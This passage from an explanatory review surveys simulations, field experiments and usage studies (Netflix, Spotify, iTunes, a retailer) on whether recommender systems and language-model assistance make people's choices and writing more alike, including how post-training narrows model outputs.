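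This doesn't work for items that had no chance of being recommended, such as those a service has already shown and never repeats. Krauth and colleagues fill these gaps with ratings from other rounds, assuming that a user's response to an item doesn't change over time.

They compared three versions of a matrix factorization recommender. The first learned from ratings of its own recommendations, as most real systems do. The second also recommended items it predicted users would like, but learned from ratings of randomly chosen items, so it had no feedback loop. The third learned from ratings of its own recommendations, with the correction.

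In a simulation based on film ratings, the recommender with the loop gave users more similar recommendations than the one that learned from random items, and the correction reduced the similarity. In a version of Chaney and colleagues' own simulation, the recommender with the loop gave users less similar recommendations than the one that learned from random items, and the correction increased the similarity. The correction made predictions more accurate in both simulations.

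Krauth and colleagues conclude that the amount of data and a model's assumptions can sometimes affect homogenization more than the feedback loop does. Shrinkage is one such assumption, and it pulls estimates together even when the data are random.

Krauth and colleagues measured what the system recommended, so their finding doesn't directly contradict that of Chaney and colleagues, who compared recommenders with an ideal one and measured what users chose. A recommender could make users more alike than ideal recommendations would, and make them even more alike without the feedback loop. But the finding weakens the claim that the loop made users more alike. Chaney and colleagues compared training once with training after every round, which changes how much the system learns as well as whether it learns from its own influence. Krauth and colleagues' versions all retrained equally often and differed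 only in the data they used.

### What depends on the simulated users

The simulations' results differ most on whether recommendations narrow each individual's choices, and much of the difference comes from their assumptions about users. In the purchase simulations, customers who follow the recommender always choose something from its list, with probabilities set by the recommender's scores. At full adoption, the measured similarity between customers is therefore largely the similarity between their lists. When customers choose for themselves, 40% of the options they consider are generally popular items, 40% are their own past favorites and 20% are new to them. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge that their 2025 model leaves out prices, brand loyalty and the desire for novelty.

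In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) simulated 1,000 users with more ability to judge items for themselves. Each item has a numerical quality and genre, and its value to a user is its quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's favorite. Users have rough estimates of an item's quality and genre, so they also consider what the recommender tells them. Most users' favorite genres are near 0. To a user whose favorite is 6, a film of quality 97 and genre 6 is worth 97, while a film of quality 100 and genre 0 is worth 94. But the second film probably has many more viewers, so a user who takes popularity as a sign of quality may choose it.

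Anwar and colleagues found that three recommenders relying on past choices greatly reduced the between-person variance of the genres people consumed, but barely changed the average within-person variance. Users with rare tastes moved toward the middle and consumed a wider range of genres, while those near the middle consumed a narrower range. Even personalized recommendations had this effect.

Whether users became more or less alike also depended on what information the system gave them. When it showed each item's true genre, users could find items close to their own tastes, so between-person variance rose and within-person variance fell. When it showed each item's true quality instead, between-person variance fell and within-person variance rose.

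In Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar's *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019), the users themselves have a variance penalty. They value an item they haven't tried at

μ − (γ/2)σ²

where μ is how much they expect to like it, σ² is the variance of that guess and γ is their aversion to risk. This is the basic variance penalty, with λ equal to γ/2. Trying one item also tells a user something about similar ones.

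In an example with four items, each item starts with an expected value of 0 and a variance of 1. A user tries one and finds it worth 0.5. The expected value of a similar item then rises to 0.25, and its variance falls to 0.75. A less similar item has an expected value of 0.125 and a variance of about 0.94. The similar item is now better on both measures, so users tend to stay near what they already like even without a recommender.

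Users who are averse enough to risk choose similar items even after a disappointment. If the first item had been worth −0.5, the expected values would be −0.25 for the similar item and −0.125 for the less similar one, with the same variances as before. A user who ignores risk would pick the less similar item. At γ = 2, however, the similar item scores −1.00 and the less similar one −1.06, so the user picks the similar one.

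Aridor and colleagues assume that part of an item's value is the same for everyone and that the recommender knows that part. In their model, recommendations reduce users' uncertainty about unfamiliar items, so each user explores more widely. Recommendations also give all users the same information about the shared part of the value, which leads them to many of the same items and makes their consumption more similar. More varied consumption does not always leave users better off.

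## Field experiments and usage data from recommender systems

Data from working services avoid the main weakness of the simulations, in which users behave only as their programmers assumed. Real users can ignore a recommendation, search for something else or close the app. But the results still depend on what the recommender is compared with. Suppose two randomly drawn plays are of the same item 10% of the time when a service makes no recommendations, 15% of the time with a personalized recommender, and 30% of the time when everyone sees a list of bestsellers. The personalized recommender then raises concentration by half compared with no recommendations, but cuts it by half compared with the bestseller list.

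### A newer recommender against an older one

For 60 days between February and April 2025, Netflix kept some subscribers on the version of its recommender that was in use at the start, while others had the regular version, which its engineers kept improving. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analyzed the results for 8,559,252 subscribers in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*.

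The improvements made viewing less concentrated. The HHI, the chance that two randomly drawn plays are of the same title, fell by 1.2%. The same index for recommendations fell by 5.7%. These are relative changes, so a 1% chance that two plays match would fall to 0.988%. Viewing probably changed less than recommendations because subscribers can also search for a title or continue one they already started.

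Aridor and colleagues ranked titles by number of plays to find out which ones gained share. They call the top 5% "superstars" and the bottom half the "long tail". Superstars lost share in both recommendations and viewing, and most of it went to the moderately popular titles in between. The long tail's share barely changed.

Subscribers with the improved version also watched 0.37% more hours and played 1.2% more distinct titles. They watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes, although the share of titles they watched for that long fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations led people to try extra titles, which they tended to like less than their first choices.

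The recommender's objective rewards signs of engagement, such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, which Netflix uses to predict whether people will keep subscribing. None of the engineers' changes targeted titles by popularity, so the fall in concentration was a side effect of trying to match people with titles they would watch.

The experiment doesn't show whether subscribers became less alike, because the HHI alone can't measure that and Aridor and colleagues didn't compare subscribers with one another. All six authors worked for Netflix, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment. The changes were small because the comparison covers only about two months of improvements to a system Netflix has been developing for 20 years. The number of days on which people watched something rose by 0.21%. Aridor and colleagues estimate that this is about 5% of the drop Netflix would see if it went back to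 matrix factorization, the leading method of ten years ago.

### Why thin data favor popular titles

Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a model of a recommender that falls back on popular titles when it has too little data. The value of title j to user i is

U = μ + θ

where μ is the title's average appeal and θ is how much more or less than average this user likes it. The recommender knows μ but has only a noisy signal of θ, which the model calls η. Its estimate of the title's value is

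s = μ + wη, with w = ασ² / (1 + ασ²)

Here σ² is the variance of θ, and α is the precision of the signal, or one divided by the variance of its noise. The precision depends on the quality of the technology and the amount of data about the title. When α is small, w is close to zero and the estimate stays near the title's average appeal. Estimates for titles with few plays therefore shrink toward the average, as they do for users with few ratings.

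For example, suppose σ² is 4 and better technology makes every signal four times as precise. The precision for a moderately popular title rises from 0.25 to 1, so w rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A niche title has a fifth as much data, so its precision rises from 0.05 to 0.2 and its w from about 0.17 to 0.44. The table shows one user's estimates if each signal is correct.

| Title | Average appeal | User's extra liking | True value | Estimate before | Estimate after |
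|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superstar | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Moderately popular | 6 | 3 | 9 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Niche | 3 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 5.7 |

Before the improvement, the recommender suggests the superstar title, although the user would prefer either of the other two titles. Afterward, it suggests the moderately popular one. This user would like the niche title just as much, but the recommender's estimate for it is still far too low.

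If a recommender has weak evidence about what different people like, it suggests the same very popular item to all of them. Inferring their tastes more accurately reduces this popularity bias, and people whose favorite is a less popular item gain the most.

The experiment fits the model but doesn't confirm all of it. In the main version of the model, Aridor and colleagues assume that improvements help the recommender find moderately popular favorites more than niche ones. They justify this with the formula above, but acknowledge that the assumption holds only over a certain range. If the technology were nearly perfect, further gains would go to niche titles. Netflix also made many changes at once, including to how it weights different user actions in training, so the experiment can't show that better use of thin data, rather than another change, moved viewing away from the superstars.

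### Personalized podcasts against popular ones

The Spotify experiment by Holtz and colleagues compared personalized podcast recommendations with lists of popular podcasts. From April 18 to May 2, 2019, the app showed a shelf of ten podcasts to 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on Spotify. For about half, a neural network chose the podcasts based on the music they listened to and demographic information. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular among users of the same gender, age group and country. Both sets of recommendations were meant only to increase podcast listening.

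| Measure | Popular podcasts | Personalized podcasts | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams per user | 0.077 | 0.099 | +28.90% |
| Entropy of a listener's categories | 0.620 | 0.549 | −11.51% |
| Differences between listeners (intragroup diversity) | 0.710 | 0.753 | +5.96% |
| Gini coefficient across the top 1,000 podcasts | 0.692 | 0.642 | −0.050 |

Each listener's choices covered a narrower range of categories, but listeners differed more from one another, and their streams were spread more evenly across podcasts.

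The entropy figures compare only people who streamed at least one podcast, and personalization raised the number of such people by 36%, so the two groups of listeners may have contained different kinds of people. Holtz and colleagues estimated that entropy fell by a similar amount, 11.29%, among people who would have listened with either kind of list. If the calculation includes nonlisteners and gives them an entropy of zero, average entropy instead rises by 21%, because more people listened to something.

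A more serious weakness is how little people listened. Dividing streams by listeners gives about 1.6 streams per listener in the group with popular podcasts and 1.5 in the other. With so few streams, the entropy score depends heavily on how creators label their podcasts. If a listener's only stream is of a podcast with two category labels, it counts as half a stream in each and gives an entropy of 0.69, whereas a podcast with one label would give zero. Holtz and colleagues say they could not determine how much of the fall in entropy came from podcasts with fewer labels.

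Fewer labels could also explain part of the increase in differences between listeners. Someone whose listening falls into one category is usually further from the group's average mix than someone whose listening falls into two. The Gini coefficient is better evidence that personalization spread listening out, because it is calculated from podcasts instead of categories, but it doesn't measure differences between people.

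The changes came mostly from listening that began on the home screen, where the shelf appeared. Differences between listeners rose by 14% for podcasts started there but did not change significantly for podcasts found elsewhere in the app, such as by searching. Entropy fell by about 18% for listening from the home screen and about 3% for the rest. Holtz and colleagues also cite an experiment on a news site where personalization narrowed what each reader chose, even in sections that were not personalized.

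In the comparison group, everyone of the same age group, gender and country saw the same ten popular podcasts, so it is not surprising that individually chosen lists led to more varied choices across the population. The experiment had no group without recommendations. Spotify also did not update either set of recommendations during the two weeks, so the results don't include the feedback loop that made users more alike in some simulations.

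### Algorithmic and self-directed listening

*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) compares self-directed and algorithmic listening by the same people. It covers about 70 billion song plays by more than 100 million users over four weeks of July 2019. Self-directed listening meant searching for songs or playing them from one's own collection or other users' playlists. Algorithmic listening included radio stations, personalized playlists and playlists compiled by Spotify's editors.

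Entropy treats two Beatles songs as just as different as a funk song and a Gregorian chant. To account for similarity between songs, Anderson and colleagues used 850 million playlists to represent each song as a vector. Songs that often appear in the same playlists have vectors that point in similar directions. A user's score is the average cosine of the angle between each song they played and the average of all their songs, so a high score means narrow listening. Someone who plays two songs equally often scores about 0.98 if the songs are 20 degrees apart and 0.71 if they are at right angles.

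Algorithmic listening was narrower than self-directed listening for the vast majority of users. Users whose listening became broader between July 2018 and July 2019 tended to shift from algorithmic listening toward their own playlists and collections.

This doesn't prove that algorithms narrowed anyone's listening. Anderson and colleagues point out that people may turn to recommendations when they want something similar to what they already like and explore on their own when they want variety. Also, the scores measure how narrow each person's listening is, not how much listeners resemble one another.

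Anderson and colleagues ran a randomized test, but it measured how much people listened, not how varied their listening was. For a week, 540,000 users of the free service heard playlists of songs from a particular decade, with the songs ranked in different ways. Ranking songs by similarity to a user's past listening produced more streams than ranking by popularity: 26% more for users with narrow tastes and 10% more for those with broad tastes.

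This fits Stuart Russell's premise that a recommender can get more engagement from people who are easy to predict. But among equally active Spotify users, the broadest listeners were up to 25 percentage points less likely than the narrowest to leave within a year and, if they were free users, up to 35 points more likely to become paying subscribers. If broad listening itself makes people stay, a recommender designed to maximize subscriptions over several years would do better not to narrow it. The relationship may instead exist because music lovers both listen broadly and keep paying.

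### People with recommendations and people without

Two studies compared people who received recommendations with people who did not, and both found signs that people became more alike. The first, by Hosanagar and colleagues, followed people who installed an add-on for Apple's iTunes music player in March 2007. When someone played a song, the add-on suggested music by six similar artists. It based similarity mostly on features of the music, with only 10% of the weight on other people's behavior.

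The add-on could read the history of each user's music library, so Hosanagar and colleagues knew what people had acquired before they installed it. They compared January and February with March and April for 858 of these users. They matched these users with a comparison group of 858 people who installed the add-on in May or later and so had not yet seen any of its recommendations.

Before the add-on, 24% of user pairs in the first group had acquired music by at least one artist in common, and afterward 46% had. In the comparison group, the figure was about 20% in both periods.

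Part of the increase in overlap came from volume, because larger collections are more likely to overlap. The number of songs among users of the add-on rose from 97,226 in the first two months to 173,088 in the next two. To remove this effect, Hosanagar and colleagues drew random samples of the later songs, each equal in size to the earlier total. Overlap still rose, from 24% to 35%. Relative to the comparison group, overlap rose 23 percentage points with all songs and 10 points with equal numbers of songs. A more similar mix of music therefore accounts for a little under half of the effect, and larger volume accounts for the rest.

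The add-on's design helps explain why the mix became more similar. Its suggestions depended on the artist who was playing, so two people listening to the same artist saw the same list. Among pairs who already had an artist in common, 67% acquired music by a common artist in the second period, compared with 38% in the comparison group. Pairs with no artist in common could also converge, because lists for two related artists often included the same third artist.

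Even so, sales became less concentrated. The Gini coefficient across artists fell from 0.906 to 0.877 among users of the add-on and barely changed in the comparison group. Both results can hold because people can spread their purchases over more artists and still choose the same artists as each other.

People chose to install the add-on, so those who installed it in March may have been about to change their listening anyway. Two further checks make this less likely. The March group was not converging faster than the comparison group between January and February, before either had the add-on. When some of the comparison group installed it in May, they too became more alike than those who had not yet installed it.

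About half of the March group uninstalled the add-on before the study ended, and the main results exclude them. Hosanagar and colleagues estimated the effect on everyone by replacing these people with members of the comparison group. This lowered the estimated increase in overlap from 23 points to 11, or to 4 with equal numbers of songs.

Dokyun Lee and Hosanagar, who worked on the iTunes study, then analyzed a randomized experiment on the Canadian website of a large retailer, which sold everything from groceries to jewelry (*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, 2017). Over two weeks in August 2013, the site had 1,138,238 visitors. Most saw no recommendations. About a tenth saw a panel of products that people who viewed the same item had also viewed, and another tenth saw products that people who bought the same item had also bought. Both panels used collaborative filtering,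 which bases recommendations on other customers' behavior and not on what the products are like.

Both panels increased purchases per visitor by about 5%. Both also made sales more concentrated, and the panel based on purchases did so more. Niche products sold more than they would have without recommendations, but popular products gained even more. For example, if a niche product goes from 10 of 100 sales to 11 of 120, its sales rise by 10% but its share falls from 10% to 9.2%.

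Lee and Hosanagar found no clear change in how varied each customer's purchases were. Their analysis of which products people bought together suggests that the panels helped customers explore new kinds of products, but that similar customers explored the same ones. Barlacchi and colleagues note that researchers use the term "diversity paradox" for this combination, in which each person explores more but total demand becomes more concentrated.

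The experiment had little chance of detecting a change in individual variety, though, because only 16,774 visitors bought anything and they averaged about 2.5 purchases each. The result for total sales is more reliable because it pools everyone's purchases.

### Why the results disagree

The five studies measured different things, so some of their conflicts are only apparent.

| Study | Comparison | Variety within each person | Likeness between people | Concentration across items |
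|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aridor and colleagues | Improved recommender against frozen version | Slightly more titles | Not measured | Fell |
| Holtz and colleagues | Personalized podcasts against popular ones | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Anderson and colleagues | Algorithmic against self-directed listening | Lower in algorithmic listening | Not measured | Not measured |
| Hosanagar and colleagues | Recommendations against none | Rose | Rose | Fell |
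| Lee and Hosanagar | Recommendations against none | No clear change | Rose among similar customers | Rose |

The studies conflict most clearly on concentration, which fell with Spotify's podcast recommendations and rose with the retailer's. Holtz and colleagues suggest this may be partly because they measured categories of content while Lee and Hosanagar measured sales. But the Gini coefficient fell for individual podcasts in the Spotify study and rose for both individual products and narrow product categories in the retailer study, so the difference in measures can't be the main explanation.

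The baselines differed much more. Spotify's comparison group saw lists of the most popular podcasts, which concentrate listening. The retailer's comparison group saw no recommendations and had to find products by searching or browsing. The same recommender could produce both results if it concentrates choices less than a list of the most popular items does but more than having no recommendations.

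The algorithms also differed in how much they depended on popularity. The retailer's panels could recommend a product only if enough people had viewed or bought it. The iTunes add-on relied mostly on features of the music and could suggest an artist with few sales, which may be why it reduced concentration even compared with no recommendations. Lee and Hosanagar found a similar pattern in their review of earlier research, where most of the disagreement concerned collaborative filtering. Netflix's recommender also learns from what people watch, but it has far more data about each title than the retailer had about most of its products. The Netflix experiment tested only whether improvements to the recommender reduced its bias toward popular titles.

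Concentration and likeness between people can also move in opposite directions, as they did in the iTunes study. Only two studies, Hosanagar et al. and Holtz et al., measured likeness across all users, and they used different baselines and got opposite results. The data are therefore consistent with people being most alike when they all see the same popular items, less alike with personalized recommendations, and least alike with no recommendations. No experiment has tested all three conditions on the same service.

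The experiments were also much shorter than the simulation based on Amazon purchases. The podcast and retail experiments lasted two weeks and the Netflix experiment lasted 60 days, while the simulated feedback loop ran for 24 months. The retailer retrained its algorithm every three days, but the training data also included the 60 days before the experiment, so only part of it came from purchases that resulted from the recommendations. If feedback loops take a year to make people more alike, none of these experiments would have detected the effect.

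### Objectives and lasting tastes

None of these systems had a variance penalty, so the results don't show what adding one would do. Netflix trained its recommender on signs of engagement, and Spotify trained its podcast model to predict which podcasts people would follow. The retailer's panels and the iTunes add-on looked for similar products or artists. The results do show that recommendations influence what people choose, and that weak data can push those choices toward popular items. To test the effect of a variance penalty, a company could give randomly chosen groups of users recommenders that differ only in the penalty weight λ, then compare how much users differ within each group.

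The studies also provide little evidence about lasting tastes. Anderson and colleagues found that listeners' breadth scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between July 2018 and July 2019. But two people with the same breadth score can like completely different music, so stable scores don't show that listeners' tastes stayed the same or that recommendations had no effect on them.

Holtz and colleagues came closest to a test, because they followed users for two and a half months after their experiment. The differences between the two groups shrank quickly, and some disappeared. Spotify removed the shelf of podcasts when the experiment ended, then in late May brought back the personalized version for everyone, in a less prominent position. The early fading suggests two weeks of recommendations had not given people a lasting taste for different kinds of podcasts. After the shelf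 returned, the groups would probably have become more similar anyway, because both had personalized recommendations. Also, a person who has tried one or two podcasts has had little opportunity to develop a new taste.

Effects that last are no easier to interpret. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which a short-video platform tried to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 in the morning, the platform made some users more likely to see videos of celebrities encouraging them to rest. These users' late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and their total use rose by 2.18%. Their use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

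Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender. It had shown some people fewer celebrity videos than they wanted, so it had little evidence that they liked them. The campaign produced that evidence, and the recommender kept showing them related videos. On this explanation, the users had liked celebrity videos all along, and only the algorithm's estimate of their tastes had changed. Researchers who looked only at viewing would have seen a lasting change in behavior and might have mistaken it for a change in taste. To tell the two apart, they would have to give both groups the same recommendations after the experiment, from an algorithm that had not learned from it, and see whether the groups' choices still differed.

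## Studies of people who write and choose with AI models

Unlike recommender systems, which choose among existing items, language models also write new ones, so they can affect what people produce as well as what they consume. Developers don't normally penalize variance when they train these models, but ordinary training can still make the models' answers less varied. People who draw on those answers may then produce more similar work.

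### How training narrows a model's answers

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The resulting base model can continue any text plausibly. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference training, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers make the model more likely to give the kind the raters chose.

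Developers usually limit how far preference training can move the model. With the standard limit, the fully trained model gives answer y with a probability proportional to

p(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Here p(y) is the probability before preference training, r(y) is a score estimated from the raters' choices, and β sets how strongly the limit keeps the model close to p(y). The formula contains no variance term, but a small β turns slight differences in score into large differences in probability.

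For instance, a model might be equally likely to give a formal or a casual answer, and 60% of raters might prefer the formal one. The usual way of estimating scores puts the formal answer ahead by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. At β = 0.1, the formal answer becomes about 58 times as likely as the casual one, so the model gives it 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred the casual answer.

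Raters also tend to favor familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling* and report finding it in preference training data. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favor answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove the bias, because it only makes the scores reflect raters' preferences more accurately.

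Suppose typicality bias adds α ln p(y) to the score. The trained model then gives equally good answers probabilities proportional to p(y)^(1 + α/β). With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 3, so three equally good answers with initial probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up at about 78%, 17% and 5%. The chance that two users with the same question get the same answer rises from 38% to 64%.

*Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compares the variety in ten open models with the variety among people. In one task, people had chosen the color they associated with a word from 88 options, twice for each word, so that each person's inconsistency could be separated from the differences between people. The researchers had each model simulate many individuals by varying its instructions or the randomness of its answers. No model's simulated people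 differed from one another as much as the real people did. Models with preference training generally showed no more variety than their counterparts without it, though some Gemma models did.

Supervised fine-tuning can reduce the variety of a model's answers more than preference training does. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models with a public version from every stage of training. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The version that reasons step by step lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning, when it learned to imitate two other models, and another 4% in preference training. The version for ordinary conversation, which was fine-tuned on answers from more sources, lost 38% and then 23%. Versions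 that skipped both stages and had only reinforcement learning kept 93% on average.

Other studies disagree about which training stage reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study with the opposite pattern, in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models' answers are more varied than the text they are supposed to match. Training therefore often reduces variety, but not always, and the effect depends on the training data as well as the method.

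Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the decline remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, a judge model rated the fully trained versions' stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. Yet the content of a set of 16 stories was equivalent to about 2.6 distinct stories, down from 6.9, even though the wording became more varied.

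Switching to another company's model may not restore much variety. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. On most tests, individual chatbots did at least as well as the average person, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's.

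### Stories written with AI ideas

For the best-known experiment on people, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group had no AI help, another could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had used AI.

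Raters scored the stories 5.4% higher for novelty when writers had access to one idea and 8.1% higher when they had access to five. Scores for usefulness rose by 3.7% and 9.0%. Usefulness covered how suitable a story was for its audience and for publication. Writers who had done poorly on a separate creativity test gained most. When they had access to up to five ideas, their stories scored about as well as those of the most creative writers.

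Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by representing each story as a vector and comparing it with the average of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with unaided writers' stories, similarity was 0.87 points higher when writers could get one AI idea and 0.72 points higher when they could get up to five. The unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Stories by writers with AI access were also about 5% closer to the AI ideas than unaided writers' stories were, which suggests that the writers stayed near the ideas they started from.

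The writers became more alike in quality because the weaker ones improved, which few people would object to. They also became more alike in content. But each person wrote only one story, so the experiment can't separate lasting differences between writers from variation among one writer's stories.

*The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, an article by Doshi, Hauser and colleagues in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, also reports better individual work and a narrower range of work across the group in several experiments, including caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

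*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant rise in similarity with AI use. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports the rise as 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a random score from AI-assisted work would be higher than one from unaided work about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

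The effect was stronger when people solved a defined problem, such as how to improve public transportation, than when they listed creative uses for a household object. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive findings, did not explain the effect.

### Autocomplete for Indian and American writers

If a model's typical answer reflects one culture, people from other cultures have to change their writing more to match it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 Indian and 58 American writers. Each wrote four short texts in English, three about their favorite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o and could accept them by pressing a key. The first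 dish it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

With the suggestions, texts became more alike within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations among Indians and 0.33 among Americans. The increase was larger between countries, where the average similarity between an Indian's and an American's text on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54, or 0.44 standard deviations.

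Agarwal and colleagues checked which group's writing had shifted toward the other's by comparing texts when only one group had AI suggestions. The suggestions brought Indian writers' texts 0.22 standard deviations closer to those of unaided Americans, but American writers' texts only 0.12 closer to those of unaided Indians.

The accuracy of software trained to tell Indian and American writers apart also fell, from 90.6% on texts written without suggestions to 83.5% on texts written with them. For the leave requests, which gave people little reason to mention national dishes or festivals, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. The convergence therefore involved style as well as subject matter. With suggestions, Indian writers used a wider range of words in each text, reaching the American level, while the two groups' writing grew more alike.

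The suggestions also changed details. One account of the festival of Diwali written without AI mentions worship of the goddess Laxmi, while one written with AI focuses on sweets, gifts and family gatherings. There is little evidence that the suggestions changed what people said they liked. Sushi appeared as a favorite food in 3 of the 36 texts that Indian writers wrote with AI and in none of the 24 written without it, and Christmas was about equally common in both groups.

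The significance tests make the similarity results look more certain than they are, because the pairs of texts are not independent. The texts by the 24 unaided Indian writers form 1,104 pairs, and each text appears in many of them.

### Rewritten texts and the spread of AI writing

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analyzed more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. Unlike most research on AI and writing, their study measures variance directly. They scored each text for the complexity of its writing and calculated how much the scores varied between texts.

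Their most quoted result, that variance fell by 21% to 50%, comes from tests in which models rewrote existing texts. They took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before the release of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro then rephrased the texts or corrected their grammar, which barely changed their meaning. Variance fell in 11 of the 12 main combinations of model, instruction and source. It fell most when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories, from 0.0091 to 0.0045. But when the same model corrected the abstracts, variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111, although that could be chance.

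These tests show what would happen if people gave a model finished texts and accepted its versions unchanged. Real writers may reject some changes or give more specific instructions. All three models are also now several generations old.

Sourati and colleagues tracked the monthly variance of 318,490 Reddit stories, 80,238 abstracts and 379,583 local news articles from 2018 on. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the trend in variance turned more sharply downward in all three. Variance among the abstracts had already been falling, but the decline became nearly three times as steep. The share of AI-written text helped predict variance in later months for the abstracts and Reddit stories, but not for local news.

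This is weaker evidence than the rewriting tests, because something else may have caused both trends. The software used to identify AI-written text flags writing that a language model can easily predict. If people began writing more conventionally for reasons other than AI, the software might flag more text as AI-written at the same time as variance fell. The software wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human texts on standard tests, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

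The timing is also unclear. Sourati and colleagues report a sharp drop in variance when ChatGPT appeared, but the drop is significant only in local news, where AI use did not predict variance. For Reddit, they used AI shares from up to 20 months earlier, which is a lot to estimate from 83 months of data. Variance on Reddit could also have fallen because unusual writers left, much as most types of users stopped visiting Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service.

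Sourati and colleagues also found that software was worse at inferring an author's traits from a text after a model had rewritten it. Its accuracy score, out of a maximum of 1, fell by 0.05 to 0.09 for all six kinds of traits. For age, the score fell from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the 0.244 expected from guessing. The software tended to wrongly label authors as older, male or Democratic.

### Letting an agent choose

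People who let an AI agent choose for them may not see the alternatives. In the CBS News article *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School says that language models give the most likely answer, and "by definition, that's average". She also says that AI tends to "play it safe within a user's preferences". These two tendencies have different effects, because the most likely choice for one person may be unusual in the population.

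Suppose Ana listens to jazz on 60% of evenings and opera on the rest, and Ben does the reverse. A personalized agent that always picks the more likely option chooses only jazz for Ana and only opera for Ben. A generic agent that has no information about either of them might choose only jazz for both. The table counts jazz as 1 and opera as 0.

| Who chooses | Ana's share of jazz | Ben's share of jazz | Within-person variance | Between-person variance |
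|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 60% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Personalized agent | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Generic agent | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The personalized agent narrows each person's listening but makes the two people less alike, and the total variance stays at 0.25.

*The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested generic and personalized agents. In the first study, GPT-4o made choices for 1,000 American Facebook users, repeatedly picking between two pages that the user already followed. The generic agent had no information about the user, while the personalized agent had a description of them. The study compared the agents' picks with random picks from the same pairs.

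In the second study, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 movies, books or podcasts from lists of 150, and agents based on GPT-5 mini picked the same number for them. The table shows how far the agents' choices differed from the comparison, in standard deviations. "Distinctiveness" is higher when the chosen items are less popular.

| Study and agent | Distinctiveness | Variety of topics for one person |
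|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages, generic | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Facebook pages, personalized | −0.08 | −0.31 |
| Movies, books and podcasts, generic | −2.20 | +0.29 |
| Movies, books and podcasts, personalized | +0.74 | No clear difference |

The generic agents chose more popular items in both studies, consistent with Matz's first claim. The personalized agents narrowed the range of topics among Facebook pages. In the second study, they did not narrow the range of topics, though a measure of how dissimilar the items were showed a small decline of 0.18. They also chose less popular items in that study than people chose for themselves, so personalized agents do not always make choices more conventional.

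Distinctiveness also doesn't measure how much people resemble one another. If an agent recommended the same obscure film to everyone, its choices would score as highly distinctive even though all its users watched the same film.

The second study also tested a milder influence, the order of the options. Some people saw lists in random order, and others saw lists that ChatGPT had sorted with or without information about the person choosing. The order made almost no difference to how popular or varied their choices were, so the agents' effects depended on people handing over the decision. Nobody had to follow through on the agents' choices, so the research doesn't show whether people would come to like what an agent picked.

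### After people stop using the tool

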